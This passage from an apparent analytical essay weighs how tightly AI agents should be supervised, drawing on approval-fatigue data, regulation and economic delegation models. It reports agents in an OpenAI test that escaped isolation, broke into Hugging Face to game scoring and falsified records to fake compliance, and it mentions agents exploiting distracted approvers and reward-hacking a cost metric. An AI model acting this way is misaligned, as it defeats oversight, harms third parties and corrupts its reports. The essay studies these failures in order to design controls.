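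*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and adds that higher ones "demand correspondingly more rigorous governance controls". More user involvement can't be one of those controls, because it would lower the agent's level. For example, a user who has to approve every refund is no longer an observer. The statement therefore makes sense only if it refers to other controls, such as narrower permissions, automatic monitoring or stricter testing.

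Feng and colleagues base their advice on choosing a level more on stakes than on open-endedness. They consider the operator level suitable for high-stakes expert work, and the approver level suitable for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. The observer level may be justified in a closed environment, or where people's interventions would make the result worse. They also warn that approvers may lose interest and approve actions without thinking, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

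Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools. A tester would run the agent alone, then add user involvement until the agent reached a required success rate. The least involvement needed would determine its level. However, this test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, not how much supervision it needs to behave well. An agent that lowered refund costs by hiding the refund form would succeed without help and so qualify for level 5.

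### Approving hundreds of actions

Suppose the cost-cutting agent takes 500 actions in a day and the manager spends 20 seconds approving each one. The approvals would take nearly three hours. Twenty seconds is long enough to read a short email but not to compare it with the customer's order. At two minutes per action, the manager would need almost 17 hours.

People tend to cope with frequent approval requests by paying less attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But about a quarter of interactive sessions began with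 permission checks turned off entirely.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it labels as risky.

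| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If the shop used both, it would catch 89.6%, so the human check would add almost nothing. The testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

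These testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on a live system, because a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Its figures from real use also favor auto mode, though the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

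The classifier would be less useful for the shop than these results suggest, because it screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and hiding the refund form is none of these. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably rejected plans because they preferred another approach, not because they noticed a danger, but users who reject plans this often are likely to be reading them.

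### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode became the default. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

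Anthropic's interpretation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The default settings also required approval, so any user who learned to change them would add to the trend.

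The most common reason for the interruptions, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. Safety was not the main reason. A programmer can run the code and see that an agent has misunderstood it, but a shop manager who watches the cost-cutting agent edit the returns page may not realise that customers will struggle to find the form.

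Anthropic found a similar pattern among businesses that use its models through their own software. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks also tend to be more open-ended, this is the opposite of what the thesis recommends. But a smaller share can still mean more supervision in total. At these rates, a person would be involved in about 9 calls on a simple task with 10 calls, and 67 on a complex task with 100. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

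The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such requests direct human attention to the decisions that an open-ended task leaves unsettled, but only if the agent says when it is uncertain.

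Only 0.8% of the tool calls in the study appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the manager would have to approve four of the cost-cutting agent's 500 actions. The number would be much higher for this agent because it writes to customers, but it could still be a small fraction of the total.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. Each agent's goal was to break into one program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI told the agents that any other approach would fail. It had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

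Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its live systems. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

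The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. They treated the instruction to use only the specified weakness as something a grader might check, and looked for ways to fake compliance. Some worked on falsifying their records because they expected the grader to read them, though OpenAI had no grader that did. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests.

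Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

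OpenAI had several chances to intervene:

- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were already using a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to an internal service, took it offline and fixed the weakness they had used.
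- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed testing. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its own agents to the intrusion.

Monitoring had partly worked, since the first alert came two weeks before the break-in. The staff who saw it had the power to interrupt the agents but didn't think it necessary. OpenAI now aims to send serious alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds could still take 360 actions in that hour.

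The scale of the incident also made it hard to inspect afterwards. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. A person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), so reading all the records would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work even if each were only a million tokens long. The investigators had six days, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the agents helping them lied, but could not rule it out.

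The incident is limited evidence about open-endedness. The goal was exact, and the agents' freedom lay in their methods and their large budgets. The incident had no comparison group with less freedom, and many other factors could have contributed, including the impossible tasks, the contact between agents and the missing safeguards. About 95% of the agents involved were running an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard product software and instructions could reduce the tendency to break into other systems by more than 99% on the same test. If that result holds up, agents with equally hard tasks can behave very differently depending on their software and instructions.

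### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it, and should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These requirements do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The obligations for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I will apply in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The shop's agents would probably fall outside both groups, no matter how open-ended their tasks are.

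Singapore published a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organisations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the factors a business should consider when it assesses an agent:

- how much error the field can tolerate
- access to sensitive data
- the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions
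- its level of autonomy
- the complexity of its task

The framework also calls for businesses to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, which is closer to selective review than to approving everything. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework warns about automation bias in people who supervise systems that have been reliable.

Neither Article 14's three criteria nor these five factors include open-endedness by name. Level of autonomy comes closest, but if it means independence from human involvement, as it does for Feng and colleagues, a very open-ended task under close supervision would score low on autonomy. Singapore's factors cover more of the concept because they include the scope of actions. Neither list clearly covers the vagueness of a goal, and that vagueness is what allows the cost-cutting agent to count hiding the refund form as success.

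### Fewer and better chosen points

Freer agents arguably need more review because they can cause harm in more ways, and fewer of those ways are foreseeable. A counterargument is that people review each request less well when there are more of them. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose one of the cost-cutting agent's 500 actions is harmful and is equally likely to come at any point. If the manager catches 17% of harmful actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, the manager has about a 6% chance of catching this one.

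Now suppose the manager reviews only the ten actions that change something for customers. If the harmful action is one of them, the manager has a 17% chance of catching it, even without spending longer on each action. In the time needed to approve all 500 actions at 20 seconds each, the manager could spend more than 16 minutes on each of the ten, which should raise the chance considerably. Reviewing ten actions is better as long as they include the harmful one at least 37% of the time.

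That condition is easier to meet in a closed task. In the refund workflow, the shop knows that only the payment can do much damage. A freer agent may cause harm through an action that nobody thought to list. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' collaboration began with an internal service they were all allowed to use, and few people would have required approval for using it.

Automatic monitoring can cover the actions that people don't review, because a classifier doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, its success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Claude Code hands control back to the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so people deal with the unusual cases. In tests with artificial attacks, the classifier still failed to stop 7% after Anthropic had improved it.

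An agent with a freer task therefore needs broader monitoring, and someone with the authority and willingness to stop it. It probably does not need a person to approve more of its actions, and requiring this could make the supervision worse.

Neither approvals nor a classifier that checks actions will catch an agent that fails to act. If the cost-cutting agent ignores customers' emails, it never has to ask for permission. The manager can find this out only by inspecting results, but a small sample is enough. If the agent ignores 5% of refund requests, a random sample of 60 requests has about a 95% chance of including at least one that it ignored. Checking the sample takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds per request.

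## Whether open-endedness should set the strength of constraints

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much discretion a principal should give an agent who is better informed but biased. Their basic model contradicts the thesis that more open-ended tasks call for stronger constraints, because in that model the agent should get more freedom when the principal knows less about the right decision. A later model, in which the agent picks from a list of projects that the principal can't see, supports the thesis. Which model applies depends largely on whether an agent's bias grows with its freedom.

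### The best cap for a biased agent

Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977, as Ball and Gao recount in *Benefiting from Bias* (2023). The shop's complaints agent fits his main example, which Anesi and Seidmann restate in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2009).

Suppose the right compensation θ for a complaint is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to L dollars. Only the agent knows θ, because only it has read the customer's messages. It prefers to overpay by b dollars, perhaps because generous payments earn it good ratings. If it pays d, the shop's loss is (d − θ)² and the agent's own loss is (d − θ − b)². The shop can't reward or fine the agent, so it can only decide which payments to permit.

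If the shop sets a cap of k, the agent pays θ + b whenever that is below k, and k otherwise. The shop's average loss is then

[b²(k − b) + (b³ + (L − k)³)/3] / L

The first term comes from small complaints, which the agent overpays by b, and the second from complaints where the cap binds. The loss is lowest when (L − k)² = b², which gives

k = L − b

At this point, the cap equals the average of the right payments for the complaints it affects. Ball and Gao give the same condition for a much wider class of problems. The formula holds when b is below L/2. With a larger bias, the shop should fix every payment at L/2.

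With L = $100 and b = $10, the best cap is $90. The shop's average loss is then 86.7 (in squared dollars), compared with 100 if it sets no cap and 833 if it fixes every payment at $50. A cap that is too strict can easily do more harm than having no cap. A cap of $80 gives a loss of exactly 100, the same as with no cap, and a cap of $50 gives a loss of 460.

Melumad and Shibano calculated the best permitted sets for this kind of problem in 1991 and found that a single range of decisions is best if the agent's preferred decision responds to circumstances about as strongly as the principal's. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives more general conditions, which hold when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

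### More uncertainty can justify more discretion

The best cap removes a share b/L of the range and permits the rest. If L measures how open-ended the task is, the effect of a more open-ended task on the share removed depends on how b changes with L.

| Range of right payments | Bias stays at $10 | Bias is a quarter of the range | Bias grows with the square of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | Cap $30 (75%) | Cap $30 (75%) | Cap $30 (75%) |
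| $0 to $60 | Cap $50 (83%) | Cap $45 (75%) | Cap $37.50 (63%) |
| $0 to $80 | Cap $70 (88%) | Cap $60 (75%) | Cap $40 (50%) |

With a constant bias, the shop should constrain the agent less as the range widens. If bias grows in proportion to the range, the permitted share stays the same. The thesis holds only in the last column, where bias grows faster than uncertainty. In the bottom right cell, the agent's preferred payment is at least $40 for every complaint, so it always pays $40 and has no real discretion.

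Wider uncertainty also makes delegation more valuable, which Anesi and Seidmann call the Uncertainty Principle. With a $10 bias, replacing a fixed payment with the best cap reduces the average loss by 67 when the range is $40, and by 747 when it is $100. They also show that the principle can fail when the possible right decisions are few and not equally likely.

### Limits that work better than a cap

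A cap is not always the best kind of limit. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which only two decisions are ever right. In the shop's terms, suppose the right payment is always either $40 or $90, and the agent prefers to pay $10 more. If the shop permits only those two amounts, the agent always chooses the right one. When $40 is right, it would prefer to pay $50, which is much closer to $40 than to $90. The best cap, $90, would let it pay $50 for every $40 complaint.

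A gap in the permitted range can also push an agent to gather information before it decides. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent has to spend effort to learn the right decision, and the best limit often forbids the decision it would make if it had learned nothing. For example, the shop could forbid mid-sized payments, so that an agent that hasn't read the complaint can't settle on a safe-looking $50.

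*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that when the bias is at least half the range, separate caps on two decisions remove all discretion, while a shared budget preserves some. Suppose the shop gives its agent $100 to divide between two complaints, each of which deserves between $0 and $100. The agent wants to overpay both customers by the same amount, so it still gives more to the one who deserves more. However large the bias, the shop's average loss is half what it would be with two fixed payments of $50. With ten complaints and $500, the loss is about a tenth of what it would be with ten fixed payments of $50.

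An open-ended task involves many decisions, so limiting the total may work better than limiting each one. But a total budget protects the shop only if the agent is equally biased on every complaint, because an agent that favoured customers who post public reviews could give them most of the money.

These results assume that the principal knows which situations are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Among fixed rules, the best gives full discretion if b is at most L/2 and no discretion if b is larger, so a wide range of possible decisions still favours discretion.

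He and colleagues also show that choosing the limit at random can do better than any fixed rule. With L = $100 and b = $50, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 2,500. Fixing the payment at $25 a third of the time and otherwise permitting anything from $50 to $100 reduces that to 1,875, and the best random rule reduces it to about 1,665. Randomizing brings almost no benefit when the bias is only a tenth of the range, and a shop might find it hard to explain to two customers with identical complaints why it applied different rules to them.

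### Choosing from projects the principal can't see

Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study a problem closer to the cost-cutting agent's. The agent has found some number of projects and may carry out one. The principal can verify what the chosen project is worth but doesn't know what the alternatives were. Armstrong and Vickers developed the model for merger policy, where a regulator sees only the merger a firm proposes.

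Each project has a value u to the agent and v to the principal. The best rule permits a project only if v is at least some threshold r(u), which rises with u when the principal gives no weight to the agent's interests. The principal should forbid some projects that would do good, because the agent may then choose a better one. Suppose the shop's agent has found two ways to save money. A shorter returns policy is worth 0.3 to the shop and better packing is worth 0.8, but the agent prefers the shorter policy. If the shop forbids it, the agent improves the packing. The ban harms the shop only if the agent has no better project to fall back on, which is less likely when it has found many projects.

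In one of their examples, u is uniform between 0 and 1, v is uniform between −1 and 1, and the number of projects is random with mean μ. The threshold is

r(u) = μu / (4 + μu)

The table follows from this formula. The last two columns give the principal's expected payoff under the best rule and under a simple rule that permits every project with a positive v.

| Average number of projects | Threshold for the agent's favourites (u = 1) | Share permitted | Average number permitted | Payoff, best rule | Payoff, simple rule |
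|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 45% | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 35% | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 18% | 3.6 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 7% | 6.5 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

This supports the thesis. As the agent gets more projects to choose from, the best rule permits a smaller share of them, and when there are very many, it permits only those that are almost ideal for the principal. The number of permitted projects still rises, even though the standard is stricter. The simple rule stops improving at 0.50, because the agent picks its favourite among the good projects regardless of how good they are.

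The permitted share does not always fall as the agent gains projects. Armstrong and Vickers describe an agent that usually has no projects and occasionally has two. The rule matters only when there are two, so it should be strict. If one more project is always available, the agent usually has exactly one, and the principal should permit almost anything beneficial.

The rule also means being most suspicious of the proposals the agent rates highest. For example, the cost-cutting agent's manager could demand stronger evidence for a proposal that promises to halve refund costs than for one that promises to save two per cent. Asking for ten proposals would help less, because the agent could pad the list with nine bad ones.

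### Which model describes an AI agent

The two models give different results because a different quantity varies in each. In Holmström's model, a wider range makes the principal less certain what is right, so the agent's knowledge is worth more. In Armstrong and Vickers's model, a longer list gives the agent more chances to find an option that suits the agent better than it suits the principal. A more open-ended task usually increases both the principal's uncertainty and the number of options.

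Holmström's model fits the complaints agent quite well. A tendency to pay $10 too much probably stays near $10, or grows in proportion, when the shop starts selling more expensive goods. The cost-cutting agent, by contrast, may choose sensible policies until it discovers that hiding the refund form works better, and its preferred action is then very far from the right one. If wider access makes such discoveries more likely, bias could easily grow faster than uncertainty. No experiment has measured this, because the studies of exploit rates mainly varied the length and difficulty of tasks.

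Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that classic delegation models assume the bias is known, which is unrealistic for AI. The random rule from He and colleagues partly addresses this objection because it needs only an upper limit on the bias, but few developers could state even that limit for a new model.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if its values almost match her own. She can reasonably delegate a particular kind of decision to a less aligned agent if that agent is better informed or has options that she lacks. This supports a version of the thesis, because letting an agent choose which problems to work on is closer to delegating every decision. The shop could trust a model to assess complaints and still have good reason not to let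 it set the refund policy.

All the delegation models assume the agent stays within the permitted set. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimization will favour resistance to control, because limits rule out some of the highest-scoring strategies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved somewhat like this when they looked for ways to fake compliance with their instructions. A cap that the payment software enforces is therefore much closer to the economists' model than a cap written in a prompt.

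### Stakes, record and checking as rival rules

Existing rules base the strength of safeguards on different factors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that regulation of self-driving cars usually depends on the vehicle's level of autonomy, while the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework are based on the level of risk. Safeguards could also depend on an agent's record or on how easy its work is to check.

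| Rule | Refund workflow | Complaints agent | Cost-cutting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-endedness | The programmer sets the steps | Free choice of method within one case | Free choice of method and of problem |
| Stakes and reversibility | One wrong refund | Several refunds, and promises in emails that nobody can unsend | Every customer, with a form that is easy to restore and trust that is not |
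| Record | 10,000 messages a month | 300 complaints a month | Four quarters a year |
| Checking the result | Compare with the order record | Reread a sample of cases | An afternoon for the savings, a year for the goodwill |

Each rule gives the refund workflow the weakest limits and the cost-cutting agent the strongest. Because the rules agree on these cases, we can't use them to tell which rule the shop should adopt, so it helps to change one feature at a time.

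Suppose a jeweller uses the refund workflow for rings that cost $20,000. The task is no more open-ended than before, but a person should now approve each refund. Or suppose the cost-cutting agent may only write proposals in a document. It still chooses its own problems and methods, yet it can do little harm until someone adopts a proposal. In both cases, the stakes are a better guide than open-endedness to how strong the constraints should be.

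The cap model shows which kind of stakes matters. If every error becomes ten times as costly, the best cap doesn't move, because underpaying a deserving customer also costs ten times as much. Stakes justify a tighter cap only when the harm from too much freedom grows more than the harm from too little. If an overpayment costs w times as much as an equal underpayment, the best cap becomes

k = L − b√w

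as long as b(1 + √w) is no more than L. With L = $100 and b = $10, the cap falls from $90 to $80 when w = 4, and to $50 when w = 25.

The constraint now removes a share b√w/L of the range, and this one formula covers the rival rules. A better-aligned agent has a smaller b. Reversibility lowers w because the shop can recover some of its overpayments, and checking lowers w too. If someone finds and corrects three quarters of the overpayments, w falls to a quarter of its former value and the share removed falls by half. Open-endedness makes constraints tighter only if it raises b or w enough to outweigh the larger L.

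Open-endedness often does raise w, or at least makes it hard to estimate. The jeweller knows a mistaken refund can cost $20,000, but the shop can't list everything that might go wrong with its cost-cutting agent, so it has to judge the stakes from what the agent can reach. PocketOS gave its coding agent a routine task in a test environment, where the stakes seemed low, but the agent could reach the live database through a forgotten token.

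The agent's record has a similar weakness. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For the refund workflow, a clean month of 10,000 messages puts the rate below 0.03%. A clean month of 300 complaints puts the complaints agent's rate below 1%. A full year of clean quarters would show only that the cost-cutting agent's rate is below 53%. Records accumulate slowest for long, varied tasks, and a new model version may make the old record irrelevant.

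Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask what to do when an AI's alignment is unknown. In one example, a doctor knows that 40% of patients need a treatment but not which ones. A correct treatment is worth 1, and an unnecessary one costs 1. If the doctor gives the AI a patient attribute that divides the population 40 to 60, an aligned AI may identify exactly the patients who need treatment, for a payoff of 0.4. A misaligned AI may persuade the doctor to treat the other 60% instead, for a payoff of −0.6, without contradicting anything the doctor knows. If these were the only two possibilities, the doctor would need to be more than 60% sure that the AI is aligned to expect a better payoff than from treating nobody.

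Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit the share of the population that the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI receives only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% of patients to be mistreated. Similarly, the shop could apply its agent's new policies to only 1% of orders. This limit doesn't depend on how the agent thinks or how good its record is.

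The case for checking comes partly from research on how firms pay people. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells the manager there what to do and monitors the work. It is much less certain how to do business in Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide how to do the work and controls the result instead, by tying the manager's pay to the project's profit.

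Prendergast cites evidence that sharecroppers and franchisees, whose income depends on what they produce, are more common or keep a larger share in riskier settings. For company executives, three studies find less performance pay under greater risk, three find more and five find no clear relationship. The argument can also reverse, because if accounts are easier to falsify in Armenia, paying for reported profit there may be a mistake. The cost-cutting agent has this problem, since the refund bill is easy to lower in ways that hurt the shop.

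### OpenAI's mathematics release

An AI agent can be given more freedom when its results can be checked well, as in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

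The model was free to choose its methods, and it published nothing on about nine in ten problems. Those failures used computing time but harmed nobody. A proof checker examines every step, so an argument can't pass by being persuasive or resembling good mathematics. In terms of the best-of-n calculation, the proxy's error is close to zero, so searching through more strategies finds more proofs.

About 400 of the manuscripts had no such code. At a week each, one expert would need nearly eight years to check them. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. A proof checker would reject a formal proof that depended on a wrong sign. It would not detect a mistake in translating the original problem into a formal statement, so people still need to read the statements.

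The release doesn't show the effect of checking alone, because the stakes were also low. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty paper within a day, but a faulty refund policy may drive customers away before anyone withdraws it.

Most tasks also have no equivalent of a proof. A proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it, while the value of a refund policy depends on what customers do over the next year. Nobody can write down the shop's interests as precisely as a theorem. Checking the result also doesn't show what the agent did to obtain it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a goal that could be checked exactly.

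Software tests, engineering simulations and accounting reconciliations fall in between. They catch many errors, but an agent can satisfy them without doing what people want, as the fake C compiler did. An agent can safely have more freedom in its method when the check is better and harder for the agent to access.

### Control and creativity

The strongest objection to tight limits on open-ended work is that they remove what makes it valuable. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman discussed this problem for search algorithms that keep producing new things. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), they asked whether anyone can predictably control such an algorithm's creativity without making it less useful. A designer who could list all the acceptable results in advance would have little need for the search.

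*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives examples of what a limit might have prevented. AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board, though Go players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth. Some viewers thought the operator had made a mistake. A rule based on expert practice would have forbidden the move. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then abandoned some of them for better ones that professionals now study.

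Dharna and colleagues conclude that "the same optimization process drives both paradigm-shifting breakthroughs and pathological exploits". If so, limiting how hard an agent searches (for example, with the rule q ≥ p/ε) or how far it may depart from normal behaviour will reduce both breakthroughs and exploits.

The reply is to restrict what happens to the agent's ideas instead of its search for them. Dharna and colleagues recommend well-defined objectives, rigorous verification and human scientific judgment, so that researchers can filter surprising proposals before acting on them. AlphaGo Zero could try millions of strange moves because it was playing against itself. Similarly, the state machine lets the cost-cutting agent investigate freely but sends its proposals to a manager.

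This reply works less well when the only way to evaluate an idea is to try it on real people. The shop can't simulate its customers accurately, so it would have to test a new policy on some of them. Suppose it tests the policy on 100 customers. If the policy seriously harms one customer in 100, there is a 37% chance that no one in the trial will be harmed. Testing it on 500 customers would reduce that chance to less than 1%, but would probably harm about five of them.
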